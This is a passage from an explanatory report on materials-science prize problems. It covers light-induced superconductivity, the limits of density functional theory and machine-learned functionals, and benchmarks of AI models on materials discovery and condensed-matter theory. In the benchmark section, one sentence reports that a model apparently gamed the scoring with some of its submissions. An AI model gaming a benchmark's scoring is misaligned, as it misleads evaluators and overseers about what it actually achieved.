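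The same films also provide some of the better evidence for superconductivity. When the experimenters sent increasingly strong current pulses through an excited film above Tc, its response changed much as it does in the ordinary superconducting state at about 16 K. An unexcited film above Tc showed no such change. Buzzi and colleagues also cite a vanishing electrical resistance, and signs of a full gap in organic salts where the pulse and the terahertz light reach similar depths. A simple increase in mobility doesn't easily explain all of this evidence, but most of the evidence comes from one group.

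### The magnetic test

Unlike a superconductor, a metal with fewer collisions doesn't expel a constant magnetic field, so magnetic measurements can distinguish between the two explanations without assuming anything about depth.

Fava, De Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic field expulsion in optically driven YBa2Cu3O6.48*, tested whether light could make a version of the yttrium cuprate YBCO with relatively few holes expel a magnetic field. Earlier experiments had used light to drive the oxygen atoms above and below YBCO's copper-oxygen sheets and found superconducting-like reflection far above Tc. To measure the field, Fava and colleagues placed a second crystal beside the sample that rotates the polarisation of light in proportion to the magnetic field. The light pulse briefly pushed some of the field out of the cuprate. The effect corresponded to a magnetic susceptibility of about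 −0.3, where −1 would mean complete expulsion.

The same group then tested K₃C₆₀ but couldn't settle the matter. In *Search for Magnetic Field Expulsion in Optically Driven K3C60*, De Vecchi, Buzzi and colleagues (2025) pressed the powder into a pellet a millimetre wide, applied a field of 0.5 millitesla and excited the pellet with light at 50 K. They found no change larger than about 50 nanotesla, or one part in 10,000 of the applied field. According to their simulations, a light-induced state like the ordinary superconductor at 4 K would have lowered the field by 115 nanotesla, so they would have seen it. A state like the one at 16 K, which the current measurements suggest, would have lowered it by only 40 nanotesla. If the state lasted only as long as the light pulse, the change would have been 2 nanotesla, because currents in the surrounding metal resist sudden changes in the field.

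The cuprate result is the best evidence for light-induced superconductivity, but its interpretation is still open. *Flux-Floquet instability in fluctuating superconductors* (2024) predicts that driving YBCO can strengthen the magnetic field rather than expel it, with a response about 100 times larger than the ordinary expulsion. In a more recent theory, *Optical and magnetic signatures of drive-enhanced coherence in phase-disordered superconducting bilayers* (2026), electron pairs already exist above Tc but are out of step, and the light brings them into step. This theory reproduces the reflection and the field expulsion qualitatively, but matching the size of the magnetic signal probably requires more than the single pair of copper-oxygen sheets in the model.

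Measurements along the sheets are also mixed. *Signatures of three-dimensional photo-induced superconductivity in YBa2Cu3O6.48* (2025) found a superconducting-like response, but with a smaller gap and a lower density of superconducting electrons than the same crystal has below Tc. The lossless part disappeared as soon as the drive stopped. Dodge and colleagues point to another group that found no light-induced superconductivity in YBCO using a different terahertz method, although that group excited the material with near-infrared light instead of driving the oxygen vibration. Independently repeating the magnetic experiment would probably do more to settle the dispute than measuring reflection again.

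### Computing a material out of equilibrium

In equilibrium, the temperature determines how many electrons occupy each energy level and how many phonons of each kind there are. For a few picoseconds after a laser pulse, the electrons and phonons may not have a temperature. A theorist then has to follow the occupation of every electron and phonon state, along with the light field inside the material, because they all affect one another.

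When excitation is weak, theorists can calculate the absorption spectrum of many crystals well, including the effect of the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. For strong pulses, one option is time-dependent DFT, which follows the electron density over time. Its steps are often about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds long, so simulating 10 picoseconds takes a million of them. Nearly all calculations also approximate the exchange-correlation functional using only the present density, although the exact functional depends on the density's whole history.

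The Kadanoff–Baym equations account for the electrons' history. They describe the electrons with a function of two times, so 10,000 time steps give 100 million pairs of times. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, so a run ten times longer takes about a thousand times as much.

Simon, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrafast dynamics and light-induced superconductivity from first principles*, reduced the problem to two sets of numbers: f(E), the occupation of electron states at each energy, and n(ω), the number of phonons at each frequency. In words, their equations are

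df/dt = pump + scattering by phonons + pairing and pair-breaking

dn/dt = exchange with electrons − (n − n_eq) / τ

where n_eq is the equilibrium number of phonons and τ is the time they take to escape from the film. DFT supplies the phonons and the strength of their coupling to electrons. At each moment the program also recalculates the superconducting gap, which takes less than a second on a laptop.

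Simon and colleagues first tested the method on lead and on LaH₁₀, the high-pressure hydrogen compound. The calculated changes in transmission and reflection followed the measured ones closely for lead and less closely for LaH₁₀. Because they scaled each set of curves to its maximum, the comparison tests the curves' shape and timing more than their absolute size.

For K₃C₆₀, the calculation produced a gap at temperatures well above the normal Tc when the pulse delivered at least about 1 mJ/cm², as in the experiments. Photons of 0.17 eV lift electrons to energies where their coupling to phonons is strongest. The electrons pair more readily at these energies, which leaves fewer unpaired electrons to block superconductivity. The calculated gap vanishes soon after the pulse, whereas experimenters have reported superconducting-like behaviour lasting nanoseconds. The method assumes that phonons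 cause the pairing, and it leaves out the strong local repulsion between electrons in K₃C₆₀. It can't be applied to the cuprates without a theory of what pairs their electrons.

Theorists have several other explanations for K₃C₆₀, including ones based on Floquet states and on light that amplifies vibrations. They also have to explain why photons of about 0.04 eV work better than the original 0.17 eV. Buzzi and colleagues report a more pronounced gap at the lower energy, with only 0.4 mJ/cm². *Giant Resonant Enhancement of Photoinduced Dynamical Cooper Pairing, far above Tc* (2026) and *Microscopic mechanism for resonant light-enhanced pair correlations in K3C60* (2026) both address this kind of resonance.

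Experimenters had reported the effect in K₃C₆₀ years earlier, so reproducing it is a fairly weak test of any theory. Simon and colleagues also predicted that CaC₆, graphite with calcium between its layers, would develop a similar gap above its Tc of about 11 K when a pulse of 0.057 eV photons hits it.

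## What does density functional theory get wrong, and can it be improved?

Density functional theory (DFT) supplied the phonons in the K₃C₆₀ calculation and the training data for the silicon oxide potentials, and Discovered Materials uses it to check the crystals that AI models propose. The remaining prize is for improving it. DFT's main errors come from one energy term that physicists have been trying to approximate better for 60 years. Since 2021, several groups have trained neural networks and other models to approximate it, with very good results for molecules and mixed results for solids.

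### From the wavefunction to the density

Schrödinger's equation describes the electrons in any material. For N electrons, in units where the electron's mass and charge are 1, the energy operator is

H = −½ Σi ∇i² + Σi<j 1/|ri − rj| + Σi V(ri)

The terms are the electrons' kinetic energy, their repulsion, and their attraction to the nuclei, which enters through the potential V. Without the repulsion, each electron would move independently and the equation would be easy to solve. With the repulsion, the wavefunction depends on all 3N coordinates together. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, storing the wavefunction takes 1,000 numbers for one electron, a million for two, and 10⁴² for the 14 electrons in a silicon atom. The electron density n(r) takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are.

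In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is enough. Suppose two different potentials, V₁ and V₂, had the same lowest-energy density n, with energies E₁ and E₂. The wavefunction that is best for V₂ can't also be best for V₁, so using it there gives an energy above E₁:

E₁ < E₂ + ∫ (V₁ − V₂) n dr

Swapping the labels gives E₂ < E₁ + ∫ (V₂ − V₁) n dr. Adding the two gives E₁ + E₂ < E₁ + E₂, which is impossible. A density therefore belongs to only one potential (apart from a constant), and the potential determines everything else about the material. The lowest energy is

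E₀ = min over n of { ∫ V n dr + F[n] }

where F[n] is the smallest possible sum of kinetic and repulsion energy for electrons with density n. F is a functional, a rule that turns a whole function into one number. It doesn't contain V, so the same F applies to silicon, water and every other material. The proof gives no practical way to calculate it.

### The Kohn–Sham scheme

A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a way to calculate most of F exactly. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't repel each other but have the same density, and wrote the energy as

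E[n] = Ts[n] + ∫ V n dr + EH[n] + Exc[n]

Ts is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, and EH is the ordinary electrostatic repulsion within a cloud of charge with density n. Exc, the exchange-correlation functional, contains everything else. Exchange arises because electrons with the same spin avoid each other, and correlation arises because all electrons do. Exc also includes the difference between the real kinetic energy and Ts.

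A program then works in a loop:

1. It guesses a density, usually by adding up the densities of separate atoms.
2. From the density it calculates an effective potential, Veff = V + VH + Vxc, where VH and Vxc measure how EH and Exc respond to a small change in density at each point.
3. It solves (−½∇² + Veff) ψi = εi ψi for one electron at a time and fills the lowest states, called orbitals.
4. It adds up |ψi|² over the filled orbitals to get a new density, and returns to step 2 until the density stops changing.

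With the exact Exc, density functional theory would give the exact energy and density. Exc is a fairly small part of the total energy, but chemistry depends on small energy differences. In a helium atom, correlation contributes about 1.1 eV to a total of 79 eV. Chemists want errors below 1 kcal/mol, or 0.043 eV, for the energy of a reaction.

### Where the approximations fail

Silicon's energy gap, or band gap, is 1.17 eV at low temperature. PBE, the most common functional for solids, gives about 0.6 eV. In pure silicon the number of free electrons is roughly proportional to exp(−gap / 2kT), so at room temperature this error makes the calculated number about 60,000 times too large. Other materials have this problem too. For a set of 15 semiconductors and insulators, *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues,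 2026) lists an average gap error of 1.18 eV for PBE, and all the simpler functionals give gaps that are too small on average.

Part of this error would remain even with the exact Exc. The true gap is the energy needed to remove an electron minus the energy gained by adding one, while researchers usually read the gap from the orbital energies εi. The two differ by a jump in Vxc when the number of electrons passes a whole number:

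true gap = orbital gap + jump

The simpler functionals vary smoothly, without a jump, so a better functional of this kind could produce excellent total energies and still get silicon's gap wrong.

Self-interaction is easiest to see in a hydrogen atom. The atom has only one electron, so there should be no repulsion between electrons. But EH is calculated as if the electron were a cloud of charge that repels itself, which adds 8.5 eV. The exact Exc would cancel all of this energy, while the simplest approximation cancels about 7.9 eV.

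In larger systems, the error spreads charge over too many atoms. If a molecule or atom has a fraction δ of an extra electron on average, its exact energy lies on a straight line between the whole numbers:

E(N + δ) = (1 − δ) E(N) + δ E(N + 1)

Most functionals give a curve that sags below the line, so they assign a lower energy to an electron split between two distant atoms than to one left on a single atom. *Simulating matter on the quantum scale with AI* (Kirkpatrick, Cohen and Gaunt, 2021) shows an older functional spreading a charge over two neighbouring molecules when it belongs on one. The same error can spread out a charge that should be trapped at a defect in silicon dioxide, which makes it harder to predict how a transistor ages.

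The simpler functionals leave out the weak attraction between distant atoms. In graphite, electrons shifting about in one layer briefly polarise the next, and the layers attract each other. For a pair of atoms, this attraction falls off with distance r as 1/r⁶. A functional that uses only the density at and near each point can't capture it when the layers' densities barely overlap. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* that PBE gives essentially no binding between graphite layers, while experiments give 43 to 52 meV per carbon atom. Researchers usually correct for this by adding a −C/r⁶ term for each pair of atoms, with C chosen for the elements involved.

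The largest failures occur in materials with strongly interacting electrons, such as the insulating cuprate that common functionals wrongly predict to be a metal. For nickel oxide, a simpler case, PBE gives a gap of about 1 eV, while the measured gap is 4 eV. PBE also puts the energy released when the oxide forms at 1.11 eV per nickel atom, compared with 2.48 eV in experiments. An error like that can make a stable compound look unstable. Researchers often correct such results by adding an energy penalty U for crowding electrons onto one atom, as in the Hubbard model, but they have to choose U for each material.

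### The ladder of approximations

Physicists arrange functionals on what John Perdew called Jacob's ladder, where each higher step uses more information about the electrons. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the amount of computation grows with the number of electrons, N.

| Step | What it adds | Cost grows as | Time for twice the atoms |
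|---|---|---|---|
| Local density (LDA) | the density at each point | N³ | 8 times |
| Gradient (PBE) | how fast the density changes there | N³ | 8 times |
| Meta-gradient (SCAN) | the kinetic energy of the orbitals there | N³ | 8 times |
| Hybrid (B3LYP, HSE) | exact exchange, from pairs of orbitals | N⁴ | 16 times |
| Double hybrid | correlation, from empty orbitals | N⁵ or more | 32 times or more |

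LDA treats each point as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. The exchange energy of such a gas has a simple formula,

Ex = −¾ (3/π)^(1/3) ∫ n^(4/3) dr

and most later functionals multiply the quantity inside the integral by a correction factor. A hybrid replaces some of this approximate exchange with exact exchange, a quarter of it in the hybrid PBE0. This reduces self-interaction and opens up the gaps: HSE's average error on the 15 materials is 0.44 eV. But exact exchange is expensive in the programs most researchers use for solids, and it works badly in metals, where the other electrons screen it. A molecule on a metal surface therefore has no good functional on the ladder, because the molecule needs a hybrid and the metal needs a simpler one.

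### DM21

Google DeepMind's DM21 was the first learned functional to attract wide attention. Kirkpatrick, McMorrow and colleagues presented it in 2021 in *Pushing the frontiers of density functionals by solving the fractional electron problem*. They trained a neural network on 2,235 examples: 1,161 reactions of small molecules with accurately known energies, and 1,074 imaginary atoms with fractional charge or spin, whose exact energies follow from the straight-line rule. The imaginary atoms were meant to teach the network a property of the exact functional that people had found very hard to write into a formula.

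DM21 worked well on molecules. Its average error was under 5 kcal/mol on a set of randomly assembled molecules designed to be unlike anything in a training set, compared with 15 for SCAN and over 30 for one leading hybrid. Gerasimov, Losev and colleagues disputed the central claim in *Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”*, arguing that the published results didn't show that DM21 had learned to handle fractional electrons in new systems.

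DM21 was never widely used. It needs exact exchange at every point in space, which makes it slower than an ordinary hybrid. On molecules containing transition metals, it was about as accurate as B3LYP or sometimes better, but the Kohn–Sham loop was often hard to converge, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023). DeepMind had also trained and tested it only on molecules. *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022) warned that functionals tend to become less accurate for molecules when they must also be accurate for solids.

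### Skala

Microsoft's Skala used far more data and a design that needs less computation. Version 1.1 was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, including some 120,000 for breaking a molecule into its atoms. Microsoft calculated most of them with wavefunction methods accurate to about 1 kcal/mol. The computing time for the standard wavefunction method grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation take 128 times as long, and nearly all the training molecules are small.

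Skala starts from the LDA formula for exchange, treats the two spins separately, and multiplies by a correction factor from a neural network with only 385,217 parameters. At each point, the network takes the same inputs as a meta-gradient functional. It then passes information from the points around an atom to a shared point at the atom's centre and back, so the factor at one place can depend on the density some distance away. Without this step, the error roughly doubles.

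Training is awkward because a functional changes the density it works on. Luise and colleagues first trained Skala on fixed densities from B3LYP, then continued for a shorter time on densities from Skala's own Kohn–Sham loop. Abdallah and colleagues' results show why the second stage matters. An early version of their own functional had an error of 3.2 kcal/mol on the densities it was trained on, but 4.5 kcal/mol on the densities it produced itself. Retraining on the new densities eliminated the difference.

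For molecules, Microsoft's Skala functional largely avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and computing time. On GMTKN55, a collection of 55 test sets for molecules, its weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for ωB97M-V, the best conventional hybrid tested, and 4.0 for DM21. Of the eight functionals compared, Skala was the most accurate on 32 of the 55 sets. Its exchange-correlation step takes at most 30% longer than a meta-gradient functional's on a graphics processor, and hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala.

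Skala still has some of the old errors. Its worst result in GMTKN55 is on the set chosen to expose self-interaction error, where its average error is 12.7 kcal/mol, compared with 8.7 for one older hybrid. It still relies on a separate correction for long-range attraction. It also makes the oxygen molecule too stiff, with a vibration frequency 9% above the measured one, although it gets the bond strength right. Similar errors in a crystal would carry over to its calculated phonons and thermal conductivity.

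### Learned functionals in solids

Skala had no crystals in its training data. The exact functional is the same for molecules and solids, so a good enough approximation would work for both. In September 2026, Pototschnig and colleagues tested whether Skala works for solids too. For 13 forms of ice, it predicted the energy holding the molecules together with an average error of 0.28 kcal/mol. But ice is a crystal of nearly intact molecules, so this test is close to Skala's training data.

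Skala was less accurate for crystals that aren't made of separate molecules. In all ten the researchers tested, including silicon, diamond and aluminium nitride, it placed the atoms too close together. The average error in the size of the unit cell was at least 0.073 ångströms, or about 1.6%. Conventional functionals designed for solids are usually off by 0.02 to 0.04 ångströms.

The band gaps were surprisingly accurate, as this comparison of average errors shows. The comparison combines Luise and colleagues' results for molecules with Pototschnig and colleagues' results for the 15 materials. The gap errors listed for B97M-V and ωB97M-V come from variants with a slightly different long-range term.

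| Functional | Type | Molecules (kcal/mol) | Band gaps (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | gradient | 8.4 | 1.10 |
| B97M-V | meta-gradient | 5.6 | 0.87 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 6.4 | 0.41 |
| M06-2X | hybrid | 4.8 | 2.06 |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 3.2 | 3.49 |
| Skala 1.1 | learned | 2.8 | 0.43 |

The two conventional functionals that do best on molecules are the worst on band gaps, which is the trade-off the 2022 article warned about. Skala avoids this trade-off here, but Pototschnig and colleagues used measured crystal structures rather than the ones Skala predicts, which are too small. They also included the inner electrons of most of the atoms explicitly. Most calculations on solids replace the inner electrons with a smooth effective potential to save time, and when the researchers did this for all the atoms, Skala's error rose to 0.78 eV. That is still lower than PBE's error but no longer close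 to a hybrid's.

Abdallah and colleagues included solids in the training data from the start. They trained their functional, CIDER26SS, on only 2,670 data points, which covered molecules, metals and molecules on metal surfaces. It uses Gaussian process regression instead of a neural network, and predicts by comparing a new case with known ones, much like the silicon oxide potential of Cvitkovich and colleagues. Its inputs describe the density around each point without using the positions of the atoms, which Skala's network uses even though the exact functional doesn't need them.

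The researchers' main test of CIDER26SS was carbon monoxide on platinum, a well-known failure of DFT. In experiments, the molecule sits directly above a platinum atom, but PBE and similar functionals predict that it sits in the hollow between three atoms. CIDER26SS predicted the correct position and a binding energy of 1.23 eV, within the measured range of 1.20 to 1.28 eV. It did almost as well after the researchers removed all solid platinum from the training data. An older functional, vdW-DF2, also predicts the correct position, but only because it predicts a platinum crystal that is 5.8% too large.

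Adding solids to the training data made the model somewhat less accurate on molecules, raising its GMTKN55 error from 3.2 to 4.1 kcal/mol even though it had trained on that collection. CIDER26SS gives graphite an interlayer binding energy of 42 meV per atom, close to experiment, without an added long-range term. It fails at greater distances, giving an oxygen molecule on graphene about a quarter of the binding energy that a more accurate method gives. For nickel oxide, it predicts a formation energy of 1.54 eV, which corrects less than a third of PBE's error. Abdallah and colleagues suggest the cause is a lack of insulators and semiconductors in the training data. If so, CIDER26SS is a poor choice for dielectrics until it is trained on them.

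### Is there a limit to how good a functional can be?

Schuch and Verstraete (2007; journal version 2009), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that calculating F accurately for every system is QMA-hard, so nobody is likely to find a fast way to do it. QMA is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes", supplied as a quantum state, though it may be unable to find that proof. It includes every problem in NP, the corresponding class for ordinary computers. A fast method for a QMA-hard problem would solve every problem in QMA quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

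The proof starts from a grid of interacting spins whose lowest energy is known to be QMA-hard to find. Schuch and Verstraete reproduced the complicated couplings between these spins with simple ones by inserting extra spins, each held almost still by a strong magnetic field. A Hubbard model with one electron per site and a large U produces the simple coupling through superexchange. They then showed that real electrons in a suitable potential behave like this model, so the electrons' lowest energy is QMA-hard to find too.

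Suppose there were a fast way to compute F. Finding the lowest energy would then only require searching over possible densities, each described by about four numbers per site. F is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and an ordinary computer could finish it quickly. The hard problem would then be easy, so computing F must itself be hard, whether with a formula or a neural network.

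The theorem assumes more accuracy than materials scientists usually need, which limits its relevance to the prize. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) sets out the formal problem, in which the permitted error in the total energy must shrink as the number of electrons grows. Materials scientists would usually accept a fixed error per atom, say 0.001 eV, so the permitted total error would grow with the sample. Schuch and Verstraete themselves note that much lower accuracy usually suffices and that DFT is very successful in practice.

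The hard cases are also artificial, since they need a separately chosen magnetic field at every site. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) leaves open whether F stays hard for densities that come from the lowest-energy states of ordinary electronic systems. Worst-case hardness also hasn't prevented practical calculations before. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete showed in *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) that DFT remains NP-complete in the worst case even with an approximate potential, yet the Kohn–Sham loop converges easily for most materials.

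### What would count as an improvement?

Schock reports only that the company wants DFT improved, and gives no threshold, test set or class of materials. Skala and CIDER26SS had already met a loose reading of that goal before the prize was announced, so the company presumably wants something more.

A new functional might not be necessary. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) leaves the functional alone and uses machine learning to correct the gaps after the calculation. With two of the most common functionals, the corrected gaps are close to experiment and nearly as accurate as those from methods that need much more computing time. That would be enough for an engineer who only needs a gap, but the correction doesn't change the energies or forces, so it wouldn't help with the silicon interface or with phonons.

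Faster calculations would also be an improvement. Ickler, Hermann and Hamprecht (2026), in *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems*, trained a network to calculate the kinetic energy as well as Exc directly from the density, which removes the orbitals and the slowest step of the loop. For crystals of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen outside its training data, its energies were within 0.007 eV per atom of ordinary Kohn–Sham results. Because it was trained on such results, it reproduces the errors of the functional used to calculate them. A version for silicon could allow much larger simulations of the interface, but they would have the same errors in describing its defects.

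A demanding but reasonable target would be a single functional that scales as N³, like PBE, with errors below 1 kcal/mol for molecules, 0.02 ångströms for crystal structures and perhaps 0.2 eV for band gaps, in nickel oxide as well as silicon. None of the functionals above comes close to meeting all of these requirements. The main obstacle may be a lack of data, since accurate reference energies are far harder to calculate for solids than for small molecules. Pototschnig and colleagues propose calculating these energies for solids with wavefunction methods and quantum Monte Carlo, then retraining Skala on them.

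## How well do AI models do at materials research?

As of late 2026, general AI models are fairly good at finding crystals with promising computed properties but poor at explaining how to make them. They have made little progress on the five prize problems, although the only evidence for this comes from Discovered Materials itself.

### The company's trial

Before announcing the prize, the company gave frontier models internet access and left them to work alone on each problem for several days. The models made almost no progress, according to Sridhar, whose account Schock takes from TechCrunch.

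The company does not appear to have published any results. There is no public information on which models took part, what instructions and software they had, or who assessed their work. A model that hardly got anywhere could have produced a useful partial result or a confident wrong answer.

It would also help to know how much computing power the models had. An AI model with a web browser and a few days couldn't have produced the training data for a functional like Skala, however well it understood DFT. Simulating the growth of silicon dioxide takes a lot of computing too, but a model could at least propose a theory of the cuprates by reading and calculating. If the models had no large computer, their failure on DFT and the silicon interface is weak evidence about their ability.

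Sridhar's account is still plausible. Physicists have worked on the cuprates for 40 years, so it would be surprising if a few days were enough. But the company wants the prizes to serve as fixed benchmarks for later models, and problems that models could already solve would not be useful for that, so it had some reason to choose problems on which models did badly.

### Material Discovery Bench

In Material Discovery Bench, a test that Discovered Materials released in August 2026, AI models search for a new dielectric that conducts heat well enough to cool stacked chips. The models decide for themselves which crystals to try and which simulations to run. One run uses 30 to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) and takes about eight hours, according to the founders.

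A candidate has to meet all of these conditions:

- a thermal conductivity (κ) above 20 watts per metre per kelvin;
- a dielectric constant below 10;
- a Young's modulus, which measures resistance to stretching, of at least 20 gigapascals, and a shear modulus, which measures resistance to sideways distortion, of at least 6;
- dynamic stability, meaning that no small movement of the atoms lowers the energy.

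The stiffness limits are easy to meet, since ordinary silicon dioxide glass has a Young's modulus of about 70 gigapascals. The limits on κ and the dielectric constant are harder to meet together, but some kinds of compound easily meet both. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 calculated a κ of 684 and a dielectric constant of 4.47 for C₂H, a diamond-like compound of carbon and hydrogen. A slightly modified diamond can keep many of the properties that make diamond conduct heat well.

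The candidate also has to be new. According to EconoTimes, the company counts a material as new if there is no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions, so a compound that chemists have known for decades as a powder could qualify.

The company considered only crystals, because few glasses or polymers have a κ above 2 or 3. That makes sense for a search based on simulation, but it may not suit chip manufacturing. The founders say people in the chip industry keep telling them that crystalline films are unrealistic and that most usable films will have no regular structure.

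### Scores and recipes

The company tested three models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna), three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5), and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All seven found materials that passed the computational tests.

Each submission also had to include a synthesis recipe. Specialists in depositing thin films, from recent PhDs to professors, wrote the grading criteria, and a language model applied them. The company says the specialists also checked and calibrated the grading. It published a breakdown of the verdicts for four models:

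| Model | Materials found per run | New submissions | Would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 222 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | not given | not given | not given | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | not given | not given | not given | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
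| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 160 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | not given | not given | not given | 0 |

The verdicts for Opus 5 and Fable 5 add up to 224 and 163, slightly more than the company's totals, but the difference is too small to matter.

The company's figure of more than 500 new materials is harder to interpret. The four models in the breakdown made 505 new submissions in total. If all of these had passed every test, Fable 5 would have needed about 94 runs to produce its 160 new submissions at 1.7 per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed only 20 runs to produce its 80. The company may have run some models much more often than others. It may also have counted new submissions that failed one of the tests, in which case fewer than 500 materials passed them all.

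The leaderboard lists averages without a margin of error, so small differences may mean nothing. It is a little surprising that Fable 5, from the top of Anthropic's range, came sixth, behind the cheaper Sonnet 5. This might be partly because Fable 5 spent some of its effort on submissions that gamed the scoring.

The recipes were much worse than the crystals. Of 510 verdicts, 465 (91%) were that a specialist wouldn't attempt the recipe at all. The company says recipes from Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in particular were often critically flawed or dangerous to try.

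GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the only plausible recipe, but one success is too few to rank the models by. If all four were equally good, Sol would still have had about a one in six chance of writing it, because it wrote 80 of the 510 recipes. The share of recipes that a specialist could at least attempt is more informative. It was 19% for Sol, 12% for Fable 5, 4% for Opus 5 and none for Kimi K3. The gap between Sol and Opus 5 is too large to be chance if the recipes are independent, but they may not be. In one run, Fable 5 planned to reuse what it called a "proven recipe template" for a series of carbon-hydrogen compounds, and a mistake in a template would spoil every recipe based on it.

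These scores are from August. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, which may well write better recipes.

### Why recipes are harder than crystals

Models get quick feedback when they propose a crystal. If a simulation gives a κ of 12, the model can swap one element for a lighter one and try again, many times in a single run. It can't test a recipe for making the crystal this way, because no standard program takes a list of gases, temperatures and times and calculates which crystal will form. Researchers can't yet do this reliably even for silicon dioxide on silicon, one of the most thoroughly studied films.

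A recipe for a thin film has to specify a deposition method, the starting chemicals, the equipment and the reaction conditions. Together, these have to produce the right phase, meaning one particular arrangement of the atoms. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable way to produce that phase.

A simulation will correctly show, for example, that diamond is dynamically stable. But graphite has slightly lower energy, by about 0.03 eV per atom, and carbon deposited on a hot surface usually forms graphite or soot. To get diamond instead, manufacturers fill the chamber with hydrogen and split the molecules into single atoms, which strip away graphite much faster than diamond. A model could not infer this method from diamond's structure or computed properties. It would have to know the chemistry of the growing surface or find a similar case in the literature.

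Growth temperature is another problem. Atoms that land on a surface must move to reach their places in the crystal. If each move has an energy barrier of 1 eV, it happens about 600 times less often at 400 °C, roughly the limit for a finished chip, than at 800 °C. A film grown too cold can end up disordered, with a κ far below what the model calculated for the perfect crystal, while a film grown too hot can settle into a different phase.

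Learning from experiments is slow. The company says a single laboratory run takes several hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, and the founders estimate that a serious attempt at one material takes about two weeks. At that rate, trying 500 candidates one after another would take about 19 years. The founders also say that repeating an experiment often gives different results because of small, unrecorded changes. Published recipes leave out many such details, and chemists seldom publish failed attempts, so models have less to learn from than the size of the literature suggests.

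The verdicts on the recipes are only a language model's predictions. Some rejected recipes might work, and a material with a bad recipe might be easy to make another way. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models write poor recipes than that their materials are impossible to make.

### Crystals by the million

Specialised AI systems proposed large numbers of crystals well before general models could. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that Google DeepMind's GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them were stable. It noted that a single new crystal can take months of experiments. A laboratory that worked on one crystal at a time, for a month each, would need more than 30,000 years to get through those predicted to be stable.

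Stability in this sense is different from the dynamic stability in Material Discovery Bench. It depends on whether a compound could lower its energy by separating into other compounds. Researchers calculate

ΔE = E(compound) − E(best competing mixture)

where the competing mixture contains the same elements in the same proportions. If ΔE is above zero, the compound would tend to separate, though it may do so too slowly to matter. Diamond is about 0.03 eV per atom above graphite and lasts indefinitely at room temperature.

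Riebesell (2025) reports that machine-learned potentials trained on a wide range of elements can now estimate ΔE quickly enough to screen large numbers of crystals. But a potential with a small average error can still classify many unstable crystals as stable, because so many candidates have a ΔE close to zero. Suppose 1,000 stable crystals have a true ΔE of −0.02 eV per atom and 9,000 unstable ones have a true ΔE of +0.02 eV per atom. A potential with a typical error of 0.02 eV per atom will classify about 840 of the stable crystals and about 1,430 of the unstable ones as stable, so 63% of the crystals that pass the screen will be unstable.

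The task in Material Discovery Bench is harder than GNoME's search because a candidate has to combine several properties. However, the company's list of conditions doesn't include a limit on ΔE, so a crystal could meet all of them and still tend to separate into other compounds when someone tries to make it. This may be one reason the recipes were so hard to write.

### Questions in condensed-matter theory

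At least two of the prize problems, the ones on cuprates and light, depend more on theory than on screening. In 2025, independent researchers tested AI models on this kind of theory, and the models did badly.

*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 original problems from an international panel of condensed-matter theorists. Each problem is one its author would expect a strong graduate student or research assistant to solve. The answers are numbers, formulas or choices from a list, so a program can check them, and partial answers get no credit.

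In one example, the task is to identify which of five quantities stay constant in a Hubbard model with a different magnetic field at each site. The total number of electrons stays constant because hopping only moves them between sites, but a hop can change the number of doubly occupied sites.

GPT-5, the best of 17 models, solved 30% of the problems, and the models averaged 11.4%. Eighteen problems went unsolved by every model. Some of the wrong answers violated basic symmetries, which a trained physicist can often spot without redoing the calculation. The unsolved problems included ones on quantum Monte Carlo and the density matrix renormalization group, the two methods Qin and colleagues used to test whether the Hubbard model superconducts. A model would have to understand these methods and their errors well to make a serious attempt at the cuprate problem.

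The scores are low partly because the theorists could test draft problems on GPT-4o and three Gemini models, and they used this to make the problems harder. This exaggerates the weaknesses of those models and of any others that make similar mistakes. GPT-5 wasn't one of the four, so its score of 30% is probably the fairest.

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a larger test, gave a similar result. It contains more than 520 graduate-level calculation problems on subjects including magnetism and superconductivity. The best model, Grok-4, got 28% right. Its average score was 36, counting partial credit for formulas that resembled the correct one.

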